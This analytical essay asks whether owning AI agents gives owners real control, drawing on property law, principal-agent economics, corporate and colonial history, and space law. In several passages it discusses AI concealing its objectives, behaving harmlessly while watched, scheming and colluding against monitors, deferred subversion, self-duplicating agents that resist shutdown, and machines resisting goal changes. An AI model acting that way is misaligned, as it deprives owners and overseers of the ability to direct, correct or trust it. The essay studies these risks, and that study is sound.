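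By analogy with the pigeon rule, a tax authority could argue that a person who renounced an agent never really gave it up if the agent keeps coming back to serve them. But the authority would have to notice the agent's visits and connect them to someone, which a careful owner would try to prevent. Fagan expects hidden ownership to spread through competition, because a tax-filing service that paid no tax itself could undercut one that did. Letting strangers capture and keep such services would at least make it risky to disown them. Fagan does not think letting an AI own itself and pay its own tax would help, because the AI could hide income in untraceable agents just as a human owner could. Arbel (2026) and two co-authors propose companies that AIs run but humans own, which would tie an AI's actions to a human owner.

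An agent can also lose its connection to anyone answerable for it in more ordinary ways. Cowen and Pearson mention creators who die, shell companies with no money to pay a claim, and chains of agents too long for anyone to follow. They also report that some platforms already let people create agents that keep no activity logs, have no off switch and can duplicate themselves when someone tries to stop them.

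An American appeals court has held that software nobody could control was not property under a sanctions law. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which is a record kept by a network of independent computers. Tornado Cash pools and shuffles cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 its developers permanently removed everyone's ability to change or delete the main programs, including their own. After North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder money, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it under a law that lets the government block foreigners' property, but the main programs kept running. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the law didn't cover these programs, because nobody could control them or exclude anyone else from using them.

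That decision interpreted one statute, and the programs were far simpler than an AI agent. It is still a counterexample to the first premise, because on the court's reading the machine continued to exist when nobody could own it any longer. It also shows a limit of first possession, which works only if someone can take control. An AI agent is probably easier to take control of, because it needs a lot of computing power and somebody owns the chips that supply it.

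### A newsletter with no owner on record

Fagan's simplest example is an automated newsletter that gathers stories from the web, emails them to subscribers, collects their payments and pays its own bills. If it makes $1,000 a month after costs and its founder dies leaving no record of it, the newsletter keeps going out. The founder's heirs presumably own it in law, since courts usually want evidence of intent before they treat property as abandoned, and a missing record doesn't show intent. But the heirs don't know the newsletter exists, and nobody else can tell who its owners are.

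If an investigator finds an invoice with the founder's name on it, the newsletter is traceable and the heirs can claim it. Without such a clue, if the newsletter runs on a private company's own server, Fagan's accession rule gives it to that company, which can at least shut it down. If it runs in the cloud instead, it goes to the first person to gain decrypted access.

It may not be worth anyone's while to capture the software. If breaking the encryption costs $40,000 and the newsletter is likely to last another three years, earning $36,000, a captor would lose $4,000. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties in such cases, and here anything over $4,000 would be enough, ignoring tax. The bounty is worth paying only if the capture has some further benefit, such as protecting competitors that pay tax. The case for a bounty would be stronger if the software were stealing passwords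 instead of sending out news.

Suppose the newsletter has a backup on a second cloud service that starts whenever the first copy stops. If someone captures the first copy and shuts it down to make changes, the backup takes over the mailing list and the payments. The captor has done everything Fagan's rule requires and owns the first copy, but that copy no longer has any readers or income.

### What the new owner can do

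The main objection to any scheme for assigning owners is that legal ownership does not give anyone the ability to direct the machine. This objection is strongest against accession. Fagan writes that once Parent learns of Orphan, Inc., it can take over, "so long as it has access to Orphan's code". But a tool that has set up its own company without telling anyone might well have changed the passwords, in which case Parent would have a strong legal claim to Orphan's profits but no way to give it instructions.

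Fagan has a better answer for untraceable AI, which is to withhold title until someone has taken control of it. For the same reason, Fagan opposes making the government the automatic owner of every lost AI. The government would still have to capture each one, and without competitors it would have little reason to hurry. Fagan would let the government compete with others to capture a lost AI and keep the bounty if it succeeded first.

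This answer works well for the newsletter, because anyone who can read and edit its code can change what it does. It works less well for an AI model, because someone can hold the model's weights without being able to direct its behaviour. The court in *Pierson v Post* set a stricter standard, requiring a hunter to deprive the animal of its natural liberty. Someone who has secured one copy of an AI while others keep running has not done that. If judges required control of every copy, they might find that nobody qualified. Fagan's test identifies an owner quickly, but that owner may have little control.

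Fagan also considers malicious AI that hides by imitating ordinary users, rewriting its own code, and behaving harmlessly whenever detection seems likely. Fagan again proposes a bounty, this time for whoever first eliminates the AI or takes it into custody. The bounty would have to rise with the AI's skill at hiding, and the payer would need some way to tell whether the hunter had found the last copy.

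Courts could probably find an owner for most lost machines by combining these rules, so the first premise may be largely true legally. But the argument from ownership works only if title gives owners control. Under first possession, people get title because they have already gained control, and under accession they can have title without control.

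## Delegation to machines that know more than their owners

If an owner can't tell a machine's good recommendations from its bad ones and so accepts them all, the machine mostly decides what it does, even if its ownership is known, it stays where the owner put it and it accepts every instruction. The second premise of the argument from ownership, that owners can direct what they own, is then true formally but not in practice.

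Economists have written about the same problem among people since at least 1776, when Adam Smith doubted that company directors would look after other people's money as carefully as their own. They call whoever delegates a task the principal, and whoever carries it out for the principal the agent. AI researchers use "agent" more loosely, for any system that acts by itself, whether or not it works for anyone.

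### Shareholders who own companies but do not run them

In the everyday sense a large company belongs to its shareholders, but few of them have much say in what it does. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this separation famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means had already divided the ownership of a business into interests and powers in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). People have interests in a business if they can expect to benefit from it, and powers if they can affect what it does. A child who inherits a business has large interests and almost no powers, while the child's guardian has large powers and few interests.

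For most purposes, Means counted a group as controlling a company if it could choose most of the directors, which could take very little money. By 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major American railroads, with assets of over $2 billion, through a chain of companies that each held enough shares to control the next. The brothers had invested less than $20 million, so other people had put up about 99% of the money. Managers of a company with many thousands of small shareholders could control it without such a chain, because no shareholder had enough votes to replace them.

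Scholars have since questioned how common the separation of ownership and control was. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) accepts that American companies never followed a single pattern, but still treats that separation as an appropriate reference point.

Investors kept buying shares that gave them no real control, so they must have expected to gain from them. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) analysed the costs of separating ownership from control. Someone who owns all of a company and spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office loses a dollar. After selling 90% of the shares, they lose only ten cents for each dollar spent, so they will probably spend more on offices.

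Jensen and Meckling use the term agency costs for both such losses and the cost of preventing them, and divide these costs into three kinds. A landlord who hires a property manager may pay an accountant to check the books, which is a monitoring cost. The manager may pay for insurance that would compensate the landlord for theft, which is a bonding cost. If the manager still gives the repairs to a friend who overcharges, the landlord suffers a residual loss. Hiring the manager may still be the right choice, since the landlord might do worse alone.

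An owner can monitor a machine at least as easily as they can monitor a manager. Jensen and Meckling count budgets and operating rules as monitoring, and both are easy to impose on software. Bonding is harder, because a machine that owns nothing has nothing to forfeit. A warranty from the machine's developer would give the developer a reason to take care, but it would not change the machine's own incentives. The residual loss depends on how many of the machine's choices the owner can judge.

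### Decisions that no contract or instruction covers

Economists who study property rights have a different account of what owners get. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds that another print run would be profitable. If their contract doesn't mention a second run, whoever owns the press decides whether to have one. Grossman and Hart call the right to decide in such cases a residual right of control, and "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control".

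That definition makes the second premise true almost automatically. But Grossman and Hart assume that both sides are equally well informed, so they don't consider a press owner who doesn't know whether a second run is wise. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* raises another objection, that theories of this type implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights, although it costs money to measure what people do with an asset and to stop them.

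Instructions to an AI system have gaps, just as contracts do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the two, using a contract for a crop of peas that doesn't cover what happens if the peas are rotten. The farmer and the buyer can talk when they discover the problem. An AI agent working through several hundred steps overnight will reach the gaps while its owner is asleep, and has to fill them itself. The owner has the right to decide but may never learn that there was a decision to make. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had sometimes read routine instructions too broadly.

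Who has the residual right also affects what people are willing to build. Zhang and Xu apply this reasoning to AI agents that operate a person's account on an online platform. If the platform can block the agent at will, the user and the agent's developer invest too little in making it useful, because the platform could shut them out or demand a share after they invest. If the user has an unconditional right to let the agent in, the developer invests too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the platform and other people.

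Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as a single power, the power to keep others from using an asset. They show how this power can give the owner influence over workers, whom nobody owns. In their example, a tycoon entertains on a yacht, and the chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and useless anywhere else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later bargain with the skipper and the tycoon, expects a third of the 240, which is 80, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef bargains only with the tycoon, expects half of the 240, which is 120, and learns the cuisine.

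The chef serves the tycoon's interests because the tycoon controls access to the galley. An AI system differs from the chef because it is both the worker and part of the asset. Its owner can still deny it access to chips, data and bank accounts, but this will influence its behaviour only if it wants that access later.

### How the better-informed party comes to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drop the assumption that both sides know the same things. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model shows how someone can keep full formal authority while losing most of their real authority.

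An owner and an agent have to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither party would pick a project at random. The owner's favourite would earn the owner a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite would give the agent some private benefit, such as easier work, and would earn the owner α*B* on average, where α (alpha) measures how closely their interests agree, from just above 0 to 1 (perfect agreement).

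The owner and the agent both investigate. The owner has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. If the owner learns this, it picks the best project and can ignore the agent. Otherwise it listens to the agent, who proposes its own favourite if informed. The owner approves, because α*B* is better than getting nothing by refusing. So the agent in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of investigating, the owner's expected profit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

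The table compares an owner who is as well informed as the agent with one who knows far less.

| | *E* = 0.9, *e* = 0.9 | *E* = 0.05, *e* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner decides | 90% of the time | 5% |
| Agent in effect decides | 9% | 94% |
| Nothing happens | 1% | 1% |
| Owner's profit if α = 1 | 99% of *B* | 99% of *B* |
| Owner's profit if α = 0.5 | 95% of *B* | 52% of *B* |
| Owner's profit if α = 0.1 | 91% of *B* | 14% of *B* |

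Both owners have the same legal rights. The well-informed owner profits nearly as much with a selfish agent as with a loyal one, but almost all of the other owner's profit depends on α.

The same model gives the value of formal authority, the right to decide. If the agent had that right, the owner's choice would prevail only when the agent was uninformed. With *E* and *e* fixed, the owner would lose *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, because who has the right matters only when both are informed and disagree. With α at 0.1, the right is worth 73% of *B* to the well-informed owner and about 4% to the other owner.

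An owner can also use formal authority to refuse any proposal that comes without hard evidence that it is harmless. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can check it without effort, and soft if they have to take it on trust. This rule would work when the evidence is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, but not when it is a forecast of how a foreign government will react to a new tariff.

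Aghion and Tirole also assume that the owner knows α. If α were negative, an owner who knew this would reject every proposal and earn 5% of *B* in the second case. But an owner who wrongly believed that α was positive would keep approving proposals, and would lose 42% of *B* on average if α were really −0.5. This mistake is a serious possibility with AI, because models can conceal their objectives, as Anthropic told investors about its own models.

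Owners will tend to check their machines less as the machines become better informed. An informed owner gets *B* and an uninformed one can expect α*eB*, so becoming informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B*. With α at 0.9, that is 55% of *B* if the machine is informed half the time (*e* = 0.5), but only 11% if it is informed 99% of the time (*e* = 0.99). A sensible owner would then check much less, and would be less likely to notice if α later fell.

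Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority towards the agent, and widespread use of AI would probably strengthen most of them. One is overload. An owner who can properly study 50 decisions a day has an *E* of about 0.9 if there are 55 decisions, but 0.05 if the machines raise 1,000. Another is urgency, because an owner who must choose quickly is more likely to approve without checking. AI agents can work much faster than people, and long communication delays would leave an owner even less time to step in. Having many owners can also give the agent more authority, since each owner who investigates does all the work but gets only a fraction of the benefit. This is one reason small shareholders rarely investigate their managers.

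Human organisations also have a good reason to accept some loss of control, because people stop looking for good projects if they expect their boss to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is always best for a firm, since a busy boss leaves subordinates room to take the initiative. A machine may need no such encouragement, in which case its owner can supervise it as closely as time and money allow.

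### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Formal authority over a company can be too weak to control it, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, and its board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. By 22 November, although no court had ruled against the board, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

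Lack of information was part of the problem. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But in Aghion and Tirole's basic model an informed principal always prevails, and these directors believed they knew enough to act. The case better fits a variant in which reversing the agent's decision does serious damage, as when a legislature impeaches a president, so the principal intervenes only if the decision would do more. OpenAI's directors learned only after intervening that they might lose most of the company.

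Hart and Moore's theory helps to explain why the consequences were so serious. The directors could shut employees out of OpenAI's offices and systems, but Microsoft had its own computers and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the employees could do similar work there without OpenAI's permission.

An AI model can't resign and join a competitor, because its owner keeps the weights. In this respect machines are easier to direct than staff. But OpenAI's directors gave way because the company was worth little without its employees, and an owner could be just as reluctant to lose its machines.

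### Which remedies work on machines

The simplest way for employers to get agents to act in their interest is to pay them for good results. When Aghion and Tirole add pay to their model, an agent whose bonus is worth at least as much as its private benefit always recommends the owner's favourite project. The bonus also gives the agent more real authority, because the agent investigates more and the owner less. This works only if the owner can measure what they want. Aghion and Tirole mention General Electric, which in the 1980s ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses. Head office stayed closely involved in newer fields such as aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good incentives were harder to design.

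Carlier and Davidson (2020) point out in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that AI systems will probably not work for wages. They suggest that something else the AI cares about, such as computing power, could replace money in economists' models. But an AI that would work harder for extra computing power must want it for its own purposes, and an owner might well prefer an AI that has none. Developers can also train a model to behave differently, which is more direct than paying it.

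Monitoring carries over better to machines. An owner can log every command that a program issues, run the same test on it a thousand times and cap its spending. The owner could also have one AI system check another's proposals. Fama and Jensen (1983) argue that organisations run by people who don't bear the financial risk survive partly because those who approve and check decisions are not the ones who propose and carry them out.

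But the checker is also an agent, and an owner who can't judge the first system's work may be no better at judging the checker's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the economic framework to AI systems that delegate to each other. Its main example of how the result can differ from what the principal intended is scheming, the pursuit of hidden goals. Two systems that schemed together could defeat the safeguard of dividing work between them, as an accountant and a cashier can by colluding.

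An owner can dismiss a machine without notice or severance pay. But the threat of dismissal influences only an agent that wants to continue, and a machine that wanted to continue would also have a reason to resist being replaced. If it has no such wish, dismissing it ends the harm, but the threat of dismissal would not have prevented it. The replacement also has to be different, because another copy of the same model would be the same agent.

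Reputation restrains people who hope for more work from the same client, or from others who hear about them. A single model can do millions of jobs in a month, so it builds a record much faster than any person. The record is useful only if the model behaves the same way when the stakes rise. A model could behave well for years while waiting for a better opportunity to subvert its owner, which AI researchers call deferred subversion. Carlier and Davidson doubt that AI systems too powerful for the police or army to restrain would gain much from continuing to cooperate with people.

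Competition between agents limits what each can demand. Carlier and Davidson think it might be fiercer among AI systems than among people, because copying a program is much easier than training another worker. They first wrote that agents would inevitably keep something for themselves, but revised this to say that they might, after the commenter Wei Dai asked why competition wouldn't eliminate that gain. Rivals could also point out flaws in one another's proposals, which would help an owner who couldn't find them alone. Both benefits are unlikely if the competitors are copies of one model, because copies would tend to make the same mistakes and might easily cooperate against the owner.

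### Whether cleverer agents serve their owners worse

Carlier and Davidson were responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who trusts law more than shared values to protect people from machines. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson disagreed with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described two ways people could gradually lose control. AI systems might pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or few complaints to the police, until society drifted away from what people wanted. Systems that sought influence might also gain so much that people could not recover if many of the systems failed at once.

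Hanson objected that economists had studied agents at length without finding that smarter ones cause more trouble, other things being equal. Agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, when luck obscures their results, and when they can easily coordinate. But economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still typically modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers and doubted that the child would do worse with more capable ones. In Hanson's view, anyone who expects a disaster has to explain why AI is so different from the agents economists have studied.

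Aghion and Tirole's formula supports Hanson's point about the child monarch. If *E* is 0.05 and α only 0.1, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.99 increases the monarch's profit from about 10% to 14% of *B*. But the advisers' share of the decisions also rises, from just under half to 94%. The monarch is better off with the cleverer advisers but has less control of the kingdom. Hanson's argument is about whether the principal benefits, so it does not address the second premise, which is about who directs.

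Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether the scenario required enormous losses from delegation, and he said it did not. AI systems need only earn ordinary agency rents, the gains agents make because their principals can't monitor them perfectly or easily replace them. The damage comes later, when the systems use their accumulated wealth and influence for their own ends. Economists' models predict how large the rents are, but not what agents do with them.

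They also considered accidents in which an AI harms its owner through an action the owner never thought of, which Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on. In an example they borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all economic models rule out such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action available to the agent. This weakens the comparison with the monarch, because a more capable adviser may also find more harmful options that the child has never heard of.

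Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent, despite what they call "extensive searching". If those are the only ones, there is very little evidence about the situation Hanson describes, in which a child employs brilliant adults. But they did not explain how they searched, as a comment recommending the review on the forum LessWrong noted, so other researchers can't easily check whether they missed anything.

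Hanson replied that critics can attack any economic theory by pointing out that it rests on assumptions. Real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and Hanson thought economists would have modelled this if it explained many real failures. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had consulted didn't expect to learn much from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

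Hanson is right that people who predict a disaster have to argue for it, and that nothing in the economics of agency makes disaster the normal result of hiring someone clever. But economists have hardly ever studied a large gap in ability, so they can't have found that one is safe. The modest losses in their models also depend on courts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, a reply to Hanson, Stuart Armstrong argued that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, so Hanson's case relies on institutions or rivals that could stop a powerful AI from doing so. Carlier and Davidson agreed that most models assume enforceable contracts. They thought this assumption was reasonable for AI systems about as clever as people, and expected people to stop using any AI they couldn't hold to its agreements.

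### Machines that want what their owners want

People might not need to pay, watch or threaten a machine if they could choose its goals. One commenter on Carlier and Davidson's review argued that people delegate tasks to computers by writing software, not contracts, and will go on doing so. Setting a machine's motives would be like writing a contract that enforces itself, because the machine would have reason to preserve those motives. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the developer would build a machine with an α of 1. Its owner would then get 99% of *B* while making only 5% of the decisions.

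Alignment is a good reply to worries about the owner's profits, but it doesn't help the argument from ownership. The value of formal authority, *Ee*(1 − α)*B*, is zero when the machine is fully aligned (α = 1), so alignment, not title, would be protecting the owner.

The owner would also need a way to estimate α. One option is to study one decision in twenty, chosen at random, and count how often the machine's choice was worse than the best one available. This gives a fair estimate as long as the owner can judge those decisions and the machine behaves the same way whether or not it expects a check. It would not show how the machine would behave in a new situation.

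A machine's goals may also be closer to its developer's than to its owner's or user's. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Phelps described a 2023 experiment with Ranson in which AI agents did a simple online shopping task. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. Phelps and Ranson argue that such conflicts are likely because one company trains a model that many people with different values then use. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, but developers still train one model for many customers.

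Over long periods, α can fall even if the machine never changes. For example, a couple may have a machine built to earn as much as possible from the family's land, but the grandchildren who inherit it may prefer to have a forest there. As its owners, they have every right to give it new goals. But if the commenter is right that a machine has reason to preserve its motives, it may resist, unless its developer also built it to accept correction from later owners.

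## Owning machines that act far away

Distance adds to the agency costs of delegating work to a machine. Grandchildren who inherit a machine that works the family's land can walk out and see what it is doing. If it were a year's journey away, conditions might have changed by the time its reports arrived, and the grandchildren's orders would arrive later still. Someone closer could also seize the machine or, if it had goals, offer it something it wanted. Merchants and investors faced the same problem with human agents for centuries, and historians still argue about which of their remedies worked.

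### The servants of the East India Company

The English East India Company, which sent ships to Asia between 1601 and 1833, depended on employees its directors could not watch. In the eighteenth century a voyage from London to Bengal took around six months, so directors usually waited more than a year for an answer to a question. The employees bought and sold goods for the Company, but they also used its resources to trade for themselves.

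Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that this private trade, together with the threat of dismissal, helped make the servants' contracts work, even though the trade looks disloyal. Recruits also gave bonds before they started, promising to forfeit a sum of money for misconduct, but these bonds and the servants' salaries served little purpose.

Private trade made dismissal expensive for the Company's servants. Suppose a servant had a salary of £40 a year, private profits of £1,000 a year and a bond of £500 (the figures are invented). If he expected to stay ten years, dismissal could cost him £10,400 in income, about twenty times the bond. He couldn't easily keep making these profits after losing the job, because he used the Company's resources to make them. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, add that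 when agents care about their reputations, this sort of freedom can strengthen their incentives and keep a firm from filling up with people of low ability.

The arrangement left the directors with less control over their own ships. Captains also traded privately between Asian ports. Erikson and Bearman used logs, ledgers and letters to trace 4,572 voyages, and concluded that captains pursuing their own profit had created an integrated trading network that nobody intended.

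Dismissal was also a weaker threat once a servant was rich. William Bolts made £90,000 from private trade in six years in Bengal. The Company deported him in 1768, and he later persuaded the Habsburg government in Vienna to charter a rival company, for which he set up trading posts on India's Malabar coast. The Dutch East India Company had similar trouble with its crews. Monitoring reduced desertion while the company kept private trade subordinate to its hierarchy, but once private trade took priority, social ties among the seafarers reduced desertion more.

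An owner could copy the English arrangement by letting a distant machine keep some of what it earned. This would work only if the machine wanted the earnings and the owner controlled something it needed to get them, as the Company controlled ships and warehouses. A machine that could build its own ships would be in Bolts's position from the start.

### What the Maghribi traders told one another

Merchants can also discipline distant agents by sharing information about them. The Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, used agents in ports they did not visit. In *The Maghribi traders*, the economist Avner Greif defends his view that they relied on a "multilateral reputation mechanism", in which an agent who cheated one merchant lost work from all of them.

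Greif argues that merchants join a boycott on behalf of somebody else because an honest agent is cheaper to hire than a known cheat. Suppose an agent could steal goods worth 100, and would lose future work worth 60 from other merchants if they heard about it. A merchant can keep this agent honest by offering future work worth a little over 40. A known cheat has already lost the other 60, so the merchant would have to offer work worth more than 100. Each merchant therefore avoids the cheat to save money, and doesn't need to sympathise with the victim.

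One letter suggests how seriously traders took their reputations. Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, had asked an associate in Egypt to pay two of his creditors. The associate didn't, and the creditors wrote to people all around the Mediterranean. Sumhun complained that their condemnations had "reached everyone", according to Faille's review of Greif's book on medieval trade. By Sumhun's account, he was suffering for his associate's failure, a risk whenever distant merchants have to act on reports they can't check.

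The historical case is in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, find that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. In their view, some of the traders had a web of trusted associates with no clear membership, and traders also went to court to enforce agreements with agents. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than one percent of the documents' content concerns legal activity. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the threat of a lawsuit can settle a quarrel without anyone suing. The threat of a boycott can work the same way, so a shortage of recorded boycotts is also weak evidence against Greif.

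A theoretical objection matters more for machines. If agents are hard to replace, and merchants can't all see what every agent does, a merchant may prefer to keep one who cheats, and agents who expect this will cheat. Owners of AI systems could share reports far faster than the Maghribis did, but they would also need substitutes they could easily switch to. An owner with a single colony of machines in another star system would have no substitute there.

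### Bargains that turn against the owner

A government can take an asset on its territory however loyal the owner's agents are. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon set out the theory now called the obsolescing bargain, which explains why this becomes easier with time. Before a foreign company builds a mine, it can take its money elsewhere, so a government that wants the mine offers good terms. Once the company has spent a billion dollars on the mine, it can't move that investment. The government can then raise taxes or add conditions while the company's title stays unchanged, or it can nationalise the mine, as Chile did with its largest copper mines in 1971.

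Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, counted how often governments expropriated foreign firms, meaning they took them without the owners' consent. He counted "acts". One act is the forced divestment of any number of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year, so a government that took fifty foreign banks in 1972 would add only one to the count.

The 79 developing countries covered had 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. Of these, 28 governments carried out 374, an average of more than 13 each. The other regimes in those countries, which numbered over 270, averaged less than one each. A longer series covers 703 acts in 102 developing countries between 1922 and 2006, so most of the known cases happened between 1960 and 1985.

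If sunk investment alone led to expropriation, expropriations should be spread much more evenly across these countries, since foreign companies had mines, oil wells or factories in most of them. Evidently a lot depended on who governed. But Kobrin's count leaves out companies that kept their title but paid higher and higher taxes, so it understates how often the bargain worsened for owners.

The government also has to be able to run what it seizes. An owner who supplies the spare parts keeps some bargaining power, and a government that seized a data centre would need new chips within several years. Capable AI would weaken this protection. A mining company's engineers can go home after a nationalisation, but robots that knew how to run and repair the mine would stay behind. The government would not have to learn those skills, and its main obstacle would be getting the robots to obey it.

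### Data centres in orbit

A machine in orbit has a home government but no host government. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use, approved SpaceX's plan for a million satellites that serve as data centres. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first by November 2033 and the last by November 2040. Nine companies, five of them American, plan to put data centres in orbit, but so far the FCC has approved only SpaceX's plan.

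Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty will govern who owns these satellites. Under the text published by the United Nations (2002), going into space, landing on another world or returning to Earth does not affect who owns a launched object. The country that registers the object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it, and if it is found in another country, that country must return it to the country of registry.

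"Control" in the treaty means legal authority, so a country can have it over a satellite that does not respond to any command. That authority still has some value, because a satellite passes over dozens of countries without coming under their jurisdiction. The leased aircraft that stayed in Russia, by contrast, were on the territory of a government that could re-register them and keep them flying.

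The country of registry and the owner may have different interests, however. Larsen (2011) points out in *The Draft Space Protocol and Jurisdiction over Commercial Space Assets* that diplomats wrote the space treaties to cover government operations, and that the treaties did not change as private companies took over part of the activity. If a French bank acquired an American satellite after a borrower defaulted, the United States would keep jurisdiction over it for as long as it stayed on the American registry. Article VI requires each country to authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and Article VII makes a launching country liable for damage to other countries and their people. The American government would therefore have the right and a good reason to tell SpaceX what its data centres may do. If an owner moved machines into orbit to avoid expropriation by foreign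 governments, its own government could still expropriate them.

Article VIII also fits hardware better than software. A developer would probably send a new AI model up by radio, and it is doubtful that a model sent this way counts as an object launched into space or a component of one. The satellite would have a clear owner, but ownership of the model would depend on copyright, trade secrets and contracts, as it does on the ground.

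The article covers objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body", but it only preserves ownership that somebody already has, so it doesn't settle who owns a robot that other robots have made from lunar rock. Article II forbids countries from claiming the Moon itself. Whether anyone would respect a private claim to something as large as a galaxy is a separate dispute.

Delay is hardly a problem for the planned satellites. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that they will orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up, so a radio signal could reach one overhead and return in less than a hundredth of a second. As long as a satellite accepts commands, its owner can supervise it about as closely as a computer in the next town. If it stops accepting them, nobody can go there and cut its power. Galaxy 15 restarted only after its solar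 panels turned away from the sun, but many of the new satellites will be in orbits with continuous sunlight.

### An order that takes four years to arrive

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the sun, is about 4.25 light years away. No signal travels faster than light, so a question and its answer take at least 8.5 years. Suppose a company on Earth owns a colony of self-replicating machines there, and their number doubles every year. The colony sends a message reporting that it has 1,000 machines and requesting instructions on whether to continue.

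| Years since the report left | What happens | Machines in the colony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The colony sends its report | 1,000 |
| 4.25 | The owner reads it and sends an order to stop | 19,000 |
| 8.5 | The order arrives | 362,000 |
| 12.75 | The owner learns whether the colony obeyed | 6.9 million, if it didn't |

The order reaches a population about 360 times as large as the one it was written for, and more than 99% of those machines did not exist when the report left. If the colony ignores the order, the owner could send a ship to enforce it, but at a tenth of the speed of light the ship would take another 42.5 years. By then the colony would long since have run out of something it needed for growth, or have spread elsewhere.

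The result depends on how the delay compares with the doubling time. If a colony *d* light years away doubles its population every *T* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(2*d*/*T*) between sending a report and receiving the order that answers it. Machines at Proxima Centauri that doubled every ten years would less than double before the order arrived. At ten light years with yearly doubling, the factor is about a million. An owner could insist on slow growth to keep the delay manageable, but would probably fall behind any competitor who didn't.

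The colony's bargaining position also improves as it grows. At first it may need chips or designs from Earth, which the owner can withhold. Once it makes its own, the machines no longer need the owner, and the bargain has obsolesced in Vernon's sense, though no government is involved. The owner still has title under Earth's law and might still receive whatever the machines choose to send back.

### Sending someone to watch

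An owner whose orders arrive too late can give someone on site the power to enforce them. The Royal African Company, an English company that traded in enslaved people, tried something like this with its agents in West Africa. After it lost its monopoly, those agents could also deal with its competitors. *Unprincipled Agents* codes every command in 292 letters of instruction that the company gave its slave-ship captains between 1685 and 1706. The company responded flexibly to the competition, and its captains' repeated voyages to the coast gave it a way to monitor the agents who lived there.

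The East India Company's captains were agents too, and they often disobeyed. But when a captain came home, the company could question him, compare his account with the next captain's and decide whether to hire him again. A machine that watches other machines at Proxima Centauri would not come home. Its owner would know only what it reported, years late. If it reported no trouble, the owner could not tell whether there was none or whether the watcher had joined the other machines in disobeying.

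The owner could make the watcher the only source of something the colony needs, such as working chips. The watcher could then stop the other machines from growing without waiting for Earth. But it would also control the colony, so the owner would have the same problem with one machine that it previously had with thousands. That may be an improvement if the watcher is simpler and easier to test before it leaves. A device that only counts machines and cuts off the chips at 10,000 needs no judgement, though cleverer machines might find a way to deceive or replace it.

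### Rules fixed before departure

The other substitute for orders is to settle the machines' goals in advance and make sure they last. The best-known argument that this is possible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members forget, die and are replaced by people who want other things. Digital minds could avoid this because they can be stored, copied and restored.

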